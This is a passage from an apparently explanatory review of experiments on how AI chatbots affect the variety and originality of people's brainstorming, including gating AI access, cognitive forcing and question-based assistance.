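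The control chains, in which people saw only human ideas, suggest why. People's own ideas became more alike as these chains went on, with the typical distance between ideas falling by about 0.07 over 20 people. There was no such decline with high exposure to AI ideas. Ashkinaze and colleagues think people were converging on the ideas of those before them, and that AI ideas from outside the chain interrupted this.

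#### What was different

The most important difference between the studies is the comparison group. Doshi and Hauser compared AI users with people writing alone, while Ashkinaze and colleagues compared people who saw AI ideas with people who saw other people's ideas. Human ideas can cause fixation too, as Kohn and Smith's chat-window experiments found. Everyone in Ashkinaze and colleagues' experiment saw examples, so the result shows that AI examples can be better for variety than more human examples, but not that they are better than no examples. Testing that would have required a group that saw none.

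Unlike people using a chatbot, participants also couldn't ask the AI for ideas, and they saw its suggestions mixed in with human ones. Ashkinaze and colleagues call this "passive exposure" and suggest that it may spark varied ideas even if asking a chatbot directly makes ideas more alike. Each participant submitted just one idea after ranking the examples, so nobody could fill a list by pasting in suggestions. Thinking of unusual uses for a shoe is also the kind of open task in which de Rooij and Biskjaer found less narrowing.

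A few chatbot ideas might widen the discussion if the organiser's volunteers already post their ideas on a shared board and have started repeating each other. If they would otherwise think at home without seeing anyone's ideas, this experiment gives her no reason to expect a benefit.

### A person or a chatbot as partner

*Creative or Uncreative Partner*, a preprint by Clin Lai, Roger Beaty and colleagues, describes two experiments from 2026 that compared working with AI to working with another person. The researchers registered their plans in advance and assigned people to partners at random. They studied 68 pairs of people and 72 people who each worked with an AI chatbot. Partners took turns listing creative uses for everyday objects and writing stories.

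In *Q&A* (McAuliffe, 2026), Beaty said that pairs working with AI listed slightly more uses for each object, about 12 compared with 10 for two people. The human pairs' ideas were more varied, and the gap grew as the pairs kept working. The human–AI pairs' ideas seemed more original, but the AI's ideas were about 13 words long, compared with three for the people's, and the advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for length.

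People's own ideas were also more varied when their partner was human, even after the researchers excluded everything the partner had contributed. This goes further than Anderson and colleagues' result. If the gap had come only from the AI giving different people the same ideas, removing those ideas should have closed most of it. The AI may have narrowed people's thinking, people may have put in less effort with it, or human partners may have broadened their thinking. Telling these explanations apart would require a comparison with people working alone on the same tasks. Lai suspects that people were less engaged with the AI but presents this only as one interpretation.

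In *Two-Player Alternate Uses Test* (Hemmatian, Keshmirian and colleagues, 2026), 62 students thought of uses for a book, a fork and a tin can in four-minute sessions. Each student worked with another student in one session, worked with GPT-4 in another, and read a fixed list of 16 ideas in the remaining one. After each session, they chose the best uses it had inspired, and online raters scored these for originality on a five-point scale.

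Ideas from sessions with GPT-4 scored 0.11 points lower for originality than ideas from sessions with another student (95% confidence interval from 0.37 lower to 0.16 higher). A further test ruled out a difference of more than about a third of a point in either direction, so GPT-4 was about as good a partner as another student, at least by this measure.

This is compatible with Lai and colleagues' main finding, which was about diversity, and the two experiments had consistent results on originality. Hemmatian and colleagues told GPT-4 to give one idea per turn in a single sentence, which removed much of the wordiness that Lai and colleagues had to correct for afterwards. They also blocked replies that repeated too much of the earlier conversation, so an ordinary chatbot might do worse.

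What students read beforehand may have mattered more than whether their partner was human. Among students who started with the fixed list, those who read highly creative human ideas were later more original with both kinds of partner than those who read GPT-4's ideas. The difference was 0.32 points, and it appeared even though the later sessions used different objects. The groups were small and uneven, and Hemmatian and colleagues are trying to replicate the result.

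### Groups that share one chatbot

Teams often use AI together. *Simply Incorporating Generative AI into Groups Is Not Enough* (Kamada, Manakitrungrueng and Yuizono, KICSS 2025 conference proceedings) reports the 24-person experiment mentioned earlier. University students brainstormed in groups of three in the chat program Slack, in 15-minute rounds, on how a café, a cinema, a park or a library could attract more people or sell more. In some rounds, anyone could ask GPT-4o mini in the chat for three ideas, which the whole group could see.

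Groups without AI produced an average of 17.4 ideas. Groups with AI produced only 8.1 ideas of their own (p = 0.02), about 40% of their total. That total may therefore have been around 20 ideas, slightly more than groups produced without AI. Kamada and colleagues warn that unrestricted AI use in groups may replace many of the ideas people would otherwise have had.

Some of the drop may come from tiredness or boredom rather than AI use, because every group did the round without AI first and the round with AI second. People also needed time to write requests and read the answers. They rated their own effort somewhat lower in the AI round (5.03 versus 5.67 on a seven-point scale), but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.07).

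The results for diversity are less clear:

| Human ideas only | Without AI | With AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety within each group | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Similarity to other groups' ideas | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.37 |

Variety within groups and similarity between groups both fell, but with eight groups, either change could easily be due to chance. More importantly, the researchers left the AI's ideas out of these measures. If all eight groups had put the same AI suggestion on their lists, the similarity score wouldn't have risen. The experiment is evidence that groups lost ideas of their own, but it couldn't detect the kind of overlap Meincke and colleagues found.

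In two further rounds, the students used AI in a group and then on their own. Raters judged the human ideas from the group rounds to be more original, at 3.94 compared with 3.19 on a seven-point scale. Working together may have kept people from relying too closely on the AI's suggestions. But again, the order of the rounds was always the same.

Kamada and colleagues propose dividing sessions into phases. People would generate ideas, then the AI would generate its own. Each would also combine and improve the other's ideas. They haven't tested this arrangement. It resembles Osborn's recommendation to alternate between individual and group work, with an AI replacing some of the group.

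### Whether thinking first protects the pool

Meincke recommends starting with human ideas, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East advises teams to sketch ideas before using AI. This advice makes sense, but few studies have both compared ideas across people and varied when those people used AI.

| Study | What the researchers compared | When people used AI |
|---|---|---|
| Doshi and Hauser | Different people's stories | At the start |
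| Meincke and colleagues | Different people's ideas | Not varied |
| Ashkinaze and colleagues | Different people's ideas | Always before their own idea |
| Lai and colleagues | Different people's ideas | In alternating turns |
| Anderson and colleagues | Different people's ideas | Before or after their own, as they chose |
| Hemmatian and colleagues | Originality of single ideas | During the session |
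| Kamada and colleagues | Different groups' human ideas | Whenever they liked |
| Qin and colleagues | Each person's list, and its overlap with the AI's ideas | Randomly assigned order |
| Fan and colleagues | Ratings, and distance from the AI's text | Randomly assigned order |
| Zhi and colleagues | Scores for single essays | Randomly assigned order |

Anderson and colleagues provide limited evidence on whether writing down ideas before using ChatGPT preserves variety. About two-thirds of their participants did this, listing nearly six ideas on average before turning to ChatGPT. They ended up with about as many ideas as those who went straight to ChatGPT, and their ideas were no less homogeneous. But participants chose the order themselves, and the groups were small. Both groups averaged 0.99 on the homogeneity score used for this comparison, with very little spread, so the score may not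 have been sensitive enough to detect a difference.

The best evidence for thinking first comes from two experiments by Kartik Hosanagar and colleagues, which MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East summarises without giving figures. In one, based on the *New Yorker* cartoon caption contest, researchers randomly assigned people to work without AI or to use it only for generating captions, only for choosing among their own, or for both. Captions became more alike when people used AI to generate them. When people wrote their own captions and used AI only to choose, the captions stayed about as varied as those made without AI.

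In the other experiment, people wrote stories. The stories were most alike when AI led the writing and a person approved the result, and less alike when the two worked together throughout. When people came up with the ideas and AI drafted the text, the stories were nearly as varied as those written without AI.

These results show that people can use AI without losing much collective diversity, provided they supply the ideas. The results don't fully answer the question about order, because in the arrangements that preserved variety, AI chose among people's ideas or turned them into prose. The human-first organiser takes a greater risk by asking the chatbot for more ideas after writing her own.

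In Fan and colleagues' experiment, the human-first groups' work became more like the AI's text once they saw it. Everyone saw the same two or three suggestions, so people's work probably became more alike too.

Brainstorming before using AI protects a group's range of ideas only if people's first ideas survive, and few did in the late-AI teams in *Too Late to Prune*. The organiser can avoid this loss by collecting her volunteers' lists before any of them opens the chatbot. She will then have their 41 ideas even if the volunteers later drop some, though she still has to make sure that whoever draws up the final plan reads them.

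A direct test would give everyone ten minutes alone and ten minutes with the same chatbot, in random order, and count the different ideas across each group's final lists. Researchers would need to keep the lists the same length or report the total number of different ideas alongside average similarity. Otherwise, if people kept all their own ideas and added a few popular ones from the AI, their lists could look less diverse than those of people who had never used it.

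## Holding AI back until a person has ideas

The coastal-town organiser can only ask her volunteers to think before they open the chatbot, but software can enforce this through gating, which keeps AI output unavailable until a condition is met. Designers have tried three kinds of condition.

A timed gate opens after a fixed period, such as ten minutes. A quota gate opens once the person has written a set number of ideas. In Qin and colleagues' experiment, the button that displayed the AI stayed disabled until people had saved three ideas. An engagement gate opens when software finds evidence in the person's writing that they have started to think about the task, such as an opinion with a reason.

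| What opens the gate | What it guarantees | How to open it without thinking |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed time | A period with no AI ideas on the screen | Wait, or answer email |
| A quota of ideas | That many entries on the list | Type "beach clean-up" in three different ways |
| Evidence of engagement | Text with the features the software looks for | Copy a passage that has them |

A timed gate is also unfair to fast thinkers, who may run out of ideas and still have to wait. A quota gate lets them through sooner but can't easily distinguish good ideas from filler. An engagement gate is harder to cheat, but it assesses only the text and may not identify its source.

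In *Proceedings of the 20th International Conference on Knowledge, Information and Creativity Support*, Kamada and colleagues suggest locking the AI for a while after each use, or making it answer more slowly, but they haven't tested either idea.

Makers of tutoring software have long dealt with students "gaming the system", which means getting past a program's conditions without learning anything, for example by clicking through hints until the answer appears. Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols*, had ten students think aloud while solving chemistry problems, and classified 39 of 117 short stretches of activity as gaming. During those stretches, students often said more than usual and were more likely to notice their errors, but they planned less. They seem to have put effort into getting through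 the program. Ten students are too few to settle the matter, but Zhang and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which features of the software, such as overly abstract hints, accounted for up to 56% of the variation in gaming, more than five times as much as the students' own traits did. If brainstorming tools work the same way, a poorly designed requirement to enter ideas first could lead even conscientious people to type filler.

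### Cognitive forcing

Gating comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and deliberate pauses to avoid settling on a diagnosis too quickly. These measures, which researchers call cognitive forcing functions, interrupt a quick, habitual judgement at the moment of decision and push the person to think it through. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which applies the method to AI-assisted writing, also traces it to aviation.

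Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested whether cognitive forcing would stop people from accepting bad advice from an AI. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. The researchers compared six arrangements, and each person tried two designs:

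- no AI
- the AI's suggestion and an explanation, shown immediately
- the same, with a note on the AI's confidence when it was unsure
- the suggestion and explanation only after the person clicked a button
- the person's own decision first, then the suggestion and a chance to change the decision
- a 30-second wait before the suggestion

The last three are forms of cognitive forcing. The table shows what people did when the AI was wrong.

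| When the AI was wrong | No AI | AI shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to remove | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Got the whole replacement right | 18% | 3% | 9% |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Across all the meals, including those where the AI was right, people did about equally well with and without forcing. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment provides no evidence that deciding first works better than waiting or clicking a button.

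People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also reported slightly less trust in these designs and were slightly less keen to use them, but neither difference was significant. The abstract contains a stronger claim, that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The clearest support for this claim is correlational. People who trusted or liked a system more tended to do worse when its AI was wrong.

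Buçinca and colleagues also warn that forcing may widen gaps between people, because those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more. When the AI was wrong, these people got the whole replacement right 11% of the time with forcing, up from 2%, while the others showed no significant improvement. But both groups improved by a similar amount on the simpler choice of which ingredient to remove.

#### Why brainstorming may be different

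In the meal task, a person can check the AI's answer against their own. Someone who has already decided to remove the rice will notice if the AI suggests removing the broccoli, and one of them must be wrong. But the organiser's idea for a trawler display doesn't conflict with the chatbot's idea for a poster contest, so thinking of the display gives her no particular reason to examine the contest.

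If a gate helps in brainstorming, it's probably because people can write down ideas before the AI's suggestions can block them. Thirty seconds is enough to guess which food has the most carbohydrates, but the organiser might need several minutes to think of the trawler.

The drawbacks may differ too. Cognitive forcing didn't make people's meal choices worse overall, but student teams that got their AI assistant late produced lower-rated products than teams that had it early. Holding AI back can therefore protect people's own ideas and still lead to a weaker result.

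### Engage-to-Unlock

The most careful test of gating so far is an October 2026 experiment by Su and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and other institutions. They wanted to withhold AI until people had done some thinking, however long that took. Their 398 participants each wrote an essay of at least 200 words on the four-day working week, using summaries of two sources that supported it and two that were critical.

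The chatbot had two modes. "Teach-me" asked questions and could explain general principles of writing, but was instructed not to supply arguments or text. "Tell-me" could supply both. Engage-to-Unlock kept Tell-me locked until the draft contained a position, such as "Companies should adopt a four-day week", and at least one claim supporting it, such as "because rested staff make fewer mistakes".

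A language model labelled the parts of the draft. A complete position and a complete claim each filled half of a progress circle, and a partial version of either filled a quarter. Tell-me became available when the circle was full. On 30 essays that people had already labelled, the model scored 91.5% on a measure that combines the share of its labels that were right with the share of parts it found. The score fell to 83.6% when all seven types of part counted equally, so the model was less reliable on some types than others.

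The researchers compared four groups:

- Human-Only: 99 people with no AI
- Standard Chatbot: 98 people with Tell-me from the start
- Engage-to-Unlock: 107 people with Teach-me from the start and Tell-me after they met the criteria
- Time-Matched Unlock: 94 people with Teach-me from the start and Tell-me at a time copied from someone in the Engage-to-Unlock group

The copied times served as a control, since any delay might make people write more for themselves. If Engage-to-Unlock did better than an equally long delay that ignored what people had written, the advantage would come from linking AI access to their own work.

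Without AI help, everyone then judged eight AI-written passages about the same sources. Four misreported the evidence or drew conclusions it didn't support.

| Average | Human-Only | Standard Chatbot | Engage-to-Unlock | Time-Matched Unlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent writing | 22.6 | 23.3 | 28.0 | 27.6 |
| Minutes spent judging passages | 21.0 | 22.2 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Prompts to the chatbot | – | 3.35 | 7.70 | 5.40 |
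| Share of essay copied from the AI | – | 47% | 27% | 25% |
| Words in the essay | 277 | 308 | 299 | 286 |
| Spread of essays within the group | 0.179 | 0.188 | 0.187 | 0.188 |

#### More writing, less copying

People with Engage-to-Unlock wrote for almost five minutes longer and copied much less from the AI than people with the standard chatbot, and both differences were significant. But the time-matched group wrote for about as long and copied about as little, so there is no sign that linking access to people's own writing did more than a delay alone on either measure.

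The delay may not account for all of the benefit either. Both gated groups had Teach-me, which the standard group never had, and about 81% of prompts in the Engage-to-Unlock group went to it. Of the 98 people who unlocked Tell-me, only 46 used it. Teach-me's guidance could therefore explain much of the difference from the standard group. A fairer test of the gate would give everyone Teach-me and vary only when Tell-me became available.

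The gate may also have opened too late to help some writers. In one session the paper describes, Tell-me became available after 29 minutes, when the draft reached 200 words. The participant never prompted it and submitted 218 words. The paper's description of the gate includes no minimum length, so it is unclear whether other participants also had to write 200 words first.

#### Judging the passages

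The Engage-to-Unlock group judged the passages 4.8 minutes faster than the standard group, with no significant difference in overall accuracy, which ranged from 61.6% to 66.4% across the four groups. When they spotted a flaw, they identified its type correctly 90% of the time, compared with 78% in the standard group. Across all the flawed passages, including those they missed, they found and correctly classified 44%, which was not significantly different from 38% in the standard group or 45% in the time-matched group.

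Su and colleagues suggest that thinking harder while writing prepared people to judge the passages faster. If so, people who wrote without AI should also have been fast, but they took 21 minutes, nearly as long as the standard group. Alternatively, people who spent longer on the essay might have hurried through the second task, since total time didn't differ significantly between groups. The time-matched group counts somewhat against this, because its members spent as long writing as the faster group but judged the passages more slowly.

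#### Quality and similarity

The experiment can't show whether holding the AI back made the essays better or worse, because nobody rated their quality. Essays written with Engage-to-Unlock and with the standard chatbot didn't differ significantly in length and had almost the same number of argumentative parts (9.66 and 9.71), but the Engage-to-Unlock essays contained significantly fewer counterarguments.

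Holding the AI back could also have prevented little loss of variety, because people's essays were about equally varied in every group. The researchers measured each group's spread as the average squared distance between its essays' text embeddings and the group's average embedding. The 100 essays written entirely by the AI were less varied, with a spread of only 0.065.

The standard group's essays were nevertheless closer to the AI's. On the scale that captured the most variation between essays, they averaged about 26% of the way from the Human-Only essays to the AI's. The Engage-to-Unlock average was about 8%, significantly lower than the standard group's. The time-matched average was about 14%, not significantly different from Engage-to-Unlock's. Because everyone used the same four sources on the same topic, this is a weak test of what would happen to ten volunteers' campaign ideas.

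People who used Engage-to-Unlock reported more effort than those who used the standard chatbot (5.15 compared with 4.47 on a seven-point scale), but not significantly more frustration or disruption. They didn't feel significantly more ownership of their essays either, unlike the people in Qin and colleagues' experiment who thought before using AI.

#### What a timed gate lets through

The comparison between the two gated groups has some weaknesses. Su and colleagues recruited the time-matched group later instead of randomly assigning people to it along with the other groups, so its members may have differed from the start. A timer fault also kept 14 of them from getting Tell-me when they should have, and another 20 never got it because they finished first or were matched to someone who never unlocked it.

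The remaining 60 people show that a delay guarantees little. When Tell-me opened for them, 38 hadn't written both a position and a supporting claim, and 16 hadn't written anything. Some may have been reading the sources or thinking, but a timer can't detect whether people are doing that or just waiting.

Engage-to-Unlock would need different criteria for brainstorming. A position with a supporting claim shows that a writer has chosen a direction, but someone brainstorming should still be exploring several. A gate for the organiser might require ideas from at least two areas, such as the harbour and the shops. Nobody has tested whether software can judge that reliably, or whether people would have better ideas as a result.

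### Three ideas before the first prompt

People can also set themselves a quota without special software. *This Simple Rule Can Keep AI From Doing All Your Thinking* (Haupt, November 2026) advised readers of Time magazine to write down three ideas before asking AI, to avoid fixating on its suggestions. In Northwestern University's *Getting AI to Think with You*, Liz Gerber, a professor of mechanical engineering, similarly recommends starting with pen and paper and writing down everything that comes to mind before your thinking "gets anchored", but she doesn't set a number.

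Qin and colleagues' experiment is the closest test of the rule and used the same three-idea quota. People who wrote three ideas first felt more ownership, but the experiment didn't show whether they were less fixated once they had the AI. It also didn't compare three ideas with one or ten, so there is no particular support for choosing three.

Following the rule seems to add little time. People in that experiment took an average of 11 minutes 51 seconds when they had to write three ideas first, compared with 9 minutes 35 seconds when they could use the AI immediately. The times varied so much that this difference could be due to chance.

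Having each person come up with three ideas before using AI may preserve much of a group's variety, because people's first ideas for fitness products differed more from person to person than a language model's did. Each person would still lose any ideas they hadn't thought of yet. In the earlier memory search example, the organiser's first three ideas were all about the waterfront, so the rule would save the trawler display but let her open the chatbot before she thought of the refill scheme or the wooden forks. Continuing until she ran out of ideas would protect more of them.

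She would also have to keep her own ideas after reading the AI's. The student teams that thought first mostly failed to do this. "Think first, ChatGPT later" supports the rule only indirectly, because its students also had instructions on what to do with their ideas afterwards.

### When gating costs more than it gives

Time pressure is the clearest reason not to hold AI back. When Zhi and colleagues had people write ten-minute essays, those who had to wait for the chatbot scored lower than those who had it from the start. If the council wanted the organiser's plan in fifteen minutes, a ten-minute wait for AI would use up most of her time.

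Novices may have nothing to write while they wait for the AI. In *SuperSkillsStack* (2026), which examines AI use in design education, students described AI as most helpful early in brainstorming, when they were stuck. One group wrote that even generic suggestions "helped us get started and react to what we agreed or disagreed with". These are the students' own impressions, and they might have got started without help a few minutes later. But requiring a set number of ideas first could deny AI to the people who most need a first suggestion. Nine of the 107 people with Engage-to-Unlock never met its criteria, though the paper doesn't establish whether they struggled or didn't want the AI to write for them. Unlocking the AI after three ideas or ten minutes, whichever came first, would at least keep beginners from being locked out indefinitely.

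Some people will also resent being made to wait. An AI that offered ideas unprompted annoyed participants in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, and one called it "patronising" because it implied that teams couldn't think up ideas themselves. Participants wanted to decide when it offered ideas, and software that controls how long they must think first could cause similar irritation.

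A button that shows AI ideas only on request avoids this problem. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, it did about as well as the stricter forms of forcing. But it may not hold people back for long in brainstorming. In the food-waste experiment, where AI ideas also appeared only on request, people asked for them repeatedly.

These gates work only if people don't turn to another AI tool. Su and colleagues blocked copying and pasting between the study window and other programs, but an employer would find it hard to do that with everyone's phones. If the council's planning software required three ideas before its AI would open, a hurried volunteer could get them from another chatbot and type them in. The software would record them as the volunteer's own and the organiser would receive them that way.

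## Help that prompts ideas instead of supplying them

Gating controls when people get help from AI, but not what kind. Once the coastal-town organiser can use the chatbot, it could give her finished ideas or rewrite one of hers. It could also ask her a question, offer a hint, or show her something incomplete for her to finish.

Suppose she asks for help with her campaign against plastic waste and says her only idea so far is a display by the harbour. The table gives a possible reply of each kind.

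| Kind of help | Possible reply | What she still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Finished ideas | A refill scheme for cafés, a school poster contest or a plastic-free market day | Choose one |
| Rewriting | "Catch of the Week", a quayside show of one trawler's plastic, with labels tracing each item to its source | Accept or edit it |
| Question | Fishmongers label their fish with a name, an origin and a price. What could your display borrow from that? | Develop the display |
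| Hint | You have nothing yet about the shops or the schools. | Think of an idea for either |
| Incomplete material | "A ___ where families swap ___ for ___" | Fill the gaps |

She could submit either of the first two replies as it stands. With the other three, she has to keep thinking before she has anything to submit, so they should discourage loafing. They also contain less for her to fixate on. They can still steer her, since the question about fishmongers keeps her attention on the harbour and the hint directs it elsewhere.

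### Questions, suggestions and rewriting

Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, compared several of these kinds of help in two experiments. In the first, 486 people in the UK thought of new uses for car features such as cameras, sensors and speakers. The researchers randomly assigned them to five groups:

- Questions: the language model GPT-4.1 gave people a fact or an analogy and asked how it might inspire another version of their idea. They then chose a version to develop, and GPT-4.1 asked about the details.
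- Suggestions: GPT-4.1 offered three more novel ideas based on the person's own, then three ways to make the chosen idea more useful. People wrote the final version themselves.
- Rewriting: people wrote an idea of up to ten words, and GPT-4.1 turned it into a finished idea of up to 40 words, which they could edit.
- Ordinary chat: people used GPT-4.1 however they liked.
- No AI.

People in the first three groups all wrote an idea of their own before the AI responded, so comparing those groups tests the form of the help, not its timing.

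Four people from a car manufacturer's innovation department rated each idea's originality and usefulness on seven-point scales, and the average of the two was its quality score. Diversity was the distance between an idea's text embedding and the average embedding of the other ideas in its group. Participants rated their sense of ownership from 1 to 7 and their mental workload from 0 to 100.

| Average | Quality | Diversity | Ownership | Workload |
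|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 2.96 | 0.379 | 5.71 | 60.0 |
| Suggestions | 2.78 | 0.333 | 5.24 | 58.3 |
| Rewriting | 3.11 | 0.309 | 5.03 | 40.9 |
| Ordinary chat | 2.70 | 0.378 | 4.99 | 50.0 |
| No AI | 2.68 | 0.343 | 6.11 | 57.4 |

Only questions and rewriting produced significantly better ideas than people had without AI. Rewriting scored higher than questions, but the published averages and spreads imply that this gap could easily be due to chance. Questions led to significantly more diverse ideas than rewriting, and people felt more ownership of those ideas. People also found working with questions much harder than using rewriting, but barely harder than working without AI. Rewriting may have felt easy because it spared people most of the thinking.

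People who used ordinary chat produced ideas as diverse as those of people prompted with questions, but no better than those of people without AI. Maier and colleagues suspect that some people in the chat group strayed from the task. Irrelevant ideas are usually very different from everyone else's, so they raise the diversity score.

The researchers also read 20 conversations from each AI group. When the AI rewrote people's ideas, 90% of them accepted its version without adding anything. When it made suggestions, 25% added nothing and 55% added only details the AI had already supplied. When it asked questions, everyone contributed something substantial of their own. One person who had proposed using car cameras for video calls learned from the AI that the cameras could see in low light, and turned the idea into a security system. The design explains some of this difference, because people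 who receive only questions have no finished text to accept.

Maier and colleagues make the stronger claim that questions left people's ideas more diverse than they had been at the start, but their measurements mostly show that the group's ideas shifted as a whole. The average distance from the centre of the group's initial ideas rose from 0.366 to 0.433. But the final ideas were only 0.379 from their own centre, so they were barely more different from one another than the initial ideas had been.

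#### The second experiment

A follow-up with 640 people used a more ordinary task, inventing a product under £40 for British university students. This time every initial idea had the same 15-word limit. The researchers also added a multi-round form of rewriting, in which people chose and edited one of three AI versions and then received two more. A panel of 320 students rated the ideas.

The table shows differences expressed in standard deviations, where 0.5 is a medium effect. The diversity figure for rewriting in several rounds is derived from the published comparisons.

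| Kind of help | Quality, compared with no AI | Diversity, compared with one-shot rewriting | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0.49 | 0.39 | 57.1 |
| Suggestions | 0.04 (not significant) | 1.04 | 52.4 |
| Rewriting in several rounds | 0.39 | about 0.25 | 46.0 |
| One-shot rewriting | 0.50 | – | 44.0 |

The quality results held up well. Questions and rewriting again improved people's ideas, while suggestions and ordinary chat again didn't.

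The diversity results were less consistent. Suggestions did little for diversity in the first experiment, but in the later one both suggestions and ordinary chat led to more diverse ideas than questions did. Questions no longer had a significant advantage over rewriting once the rewriting also took several rounds (p = 0.400). Some of their advantage over one-shot rewriting may therefore come from returning to an idea more than once.

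People again felt more ownership after questions than after either kind of rewriting. The size of each gap is uncertain because two of the paper's tables appear to swap the figures for the two kinds of rewriting. One-shot rewriting did less well on the students' interest in buying the products, which averaged 2.24 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.34 for products invented without AI and 2.51 for those developed through questions.

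These experiments give the organiser good reason to ask AI for questions if she wants to improve an idea and still feel that it's hers. They don't show whether questions would help her think of more ideas, because each person submitted only one. The researchers also didn't test people later without AI, which matters because Kumar and colleagues' coaching, which was also meant to make people think for themselves, left participants less original afterwards.

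### Teams listing the effects of an AI system

Maier and colleagues studied people working alone, while *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* examined teams that had to list an AI system's possible benefits and risks and then propose ways to reduce the risks.

Twenty-eight people helped design the AI tool in five workshops. An early version posted ideas every five to seven minutes, and reading its long messages interrupted the discussion. The final version responded only when the team asked. It gave hints while people were producing ideas, and later it could refine and group their notes. It could also look up real incidents, such as romance fraud involving relationship chatbots.

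In the ten evaluation workshops, five teams had the tool and five didn't. Six teams considered the companion chatbot, and four considered the system for allocating kidneys.

| Number listed | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, no AI | Kidneys, with AI | Kidneys, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 68 | 29 | 33 | 27 |
| Risks | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Ways to reduce risks | 78 | 54 | 59 | 29 |
| Total | 242 | 163 | 138 | 98 |

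Teams with AI listed 48% more items for the chatbot and 41% more for the kidney system. The paper gives the second figure as 22%, which matches the increase in benefits alone.

For the chatbot, raters also judged the AI-assisted teams' work better. For example, they found the risks more plausible (3.86 compared with 3.56 on a five-point scale). For the kidney system, most ratings didn't differ significantly. The AI-assisted teams' risks were more specific to that system and their remedies slightly more effective, but their benefits were less specific.

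The totals are some evidence that the AI did not displace people's own ideas. Fewer than a quarter of the ideas came directly from the AI, so if that share applies to all five AI-assisted teams, people contributed more than 285 of those teams' 380 entries, compared with 261 from the five teams without AI. By contrast, Kamada and colleagues' groups produced far fewer ideas of their own when they had AI. The difference may be due to getting hints instead of complete ideas, or to the structured methods that most of these teams used.

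Each combination of system, brainstorming method and AI access had only one team, so one unusually good team could have produced much of the effect. The raters worked in law or AI engineering and may not have recognised an insightful point about transplants. These results are therefore weak evidence that AI helps less with specialist problems, though the idea is plausible.

#### Hints first, finished ideas later

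Teams used the AI less while they were first producing ideas. They mostly turned to it when they ran out of ideas or time, and one participant said that nobody on the team had wanted it before then. Another participant found that people became "less critical of what the tool said" when they used it in a hurry.

The researchers turned these observations into advice for each stage:

- While people produce ideas, the AI should check facts on request and hint at areas to explore. It should speak up unprompted only when the team is stuck or has been silent for a long time.
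- While people organise ideas, it can group them, find duplicates and point out neglected themes.
- While people decide what to do, it can propose complete solutions, especially if time is short.

This advice is based on what participants did and preferred, and no experiment in the paper compared hints with finished ideas. The researchers also conclude that AI works better when people call on it than when it interrupts, but they used the interrupting version only in the design workshops, and they had changed the tool in other ways by the time they ran the evaluation.

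#### Detecting that a team is stuck

An AI that speaks only when a team is stuck has to recognise when that happens, and current models are poor at the similar task of judging when to offer a helpful fact in a group chat. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Chime In?*, had 89 people hold 35 group chats about research or about planning trips and events. Afterwards, participants wrote 384 factual messages that could have helped and marked when they would have wanted each one to appear.

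The researchers then replayed the chats to 15 AI models, one message at a time. The models chose a moment that at least one participant considered ideal only 19.0% of the time, and 46.4% of their choices came before anyone wanted the message. People who hadn't taken part in the chats did only somewhat better, with 23.7% of their choices ideal and 39.7% too early. When the models could read the whole chat before choosing, they picked an ideal moment 57.8% of the time, so a large part of the difficulty was not knowing what people would say next.

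The models' usual justification for speaking was that the message was relevant, and the option of waiting almost never came up. A brainstorming assistant that worked the same way would often interrupt people who were about to have an idea. Wang and colleagues didn't study brainstorming or hints, and silence may be easier to detect than the right moment to offer a fact. For now, though, letting the team press a button is safer.

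### Deliberately unfinished output

Designers have also tried leaving AI output incomplete so that people have to work on it. The researchers who ran the avatar experiment with Midjourney had proposed using partly completed or blurred images to counter fixation. Two small studies have since tried something similar.

In *Drag or Traction* (Kocaballi, Kizana and colleagues, 2026), three student and three professional designers, aged 22 to 30, each did four seven-minute tasks with a tool running GPT-4o. The tasks were to design products or services to help students with, for example, group work. The tool first showed its ideas normally, then with every second word hidden, then one word at a time, and finally as cryptic metaphors.

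Some designers used these obstacles. One scanned the broken text for keywords. Another came up with ideas while waiting for the slow text, then returned to the AI's version to adjust them. A third read a metaphor about a labyrinth and thought of a maze, then a game app. Two others mostly resisted them. One of these two had copied the AI's text word for word when it was complete, and found the obstacles "just annoying".

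| How the AI's ideas appeared | Ideas from all six designers | Without the most prolific designer |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 34 | 25 |
| Every second word hidden | 23 | 16 |
| One word at a time | 33 | 22 |
| As metaphors | 32 | 18 |

The obstacles didn't increase the total number of ideas. One designer went from nine ideas with complete text to 14 with metaphors, which makes a decline among most of the others harder to see in the total. Another, who had complained that AI doesn't challenge people's thinking, went from five ideas to one with every obstacle. The counts may understate the obstacles' benefit, since a list made from complete text could include copied ideas. Everyone also worked through the obstacles in the same order, so tiredness may have lowered the later counts.

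Kocaballi and colleagues conclude that people's tolerance of ambiguity may determine whether they find such obstacles useful. They propose that tools explain why the output is incomplete, let people choose how much difficulty they want and always let them opt out. None of these proposals has experimental support yet, and the designer who copied most might also be the first to opt out.

Wadinambiarachchi, Waycott and Wadley (2026), in *Reviving Reflection-in-Action*, tried rough pictures instead of broken text. Nine design students invented mascots for apps in three 20-minute sessions. In one session they used words to describe what they wanted, in another they drew it, and in the third they drew it and added short labels. When students drew, the AI returned what looked like a coloured-pencil sketch with new details. The students then drew their own mascots on paper.

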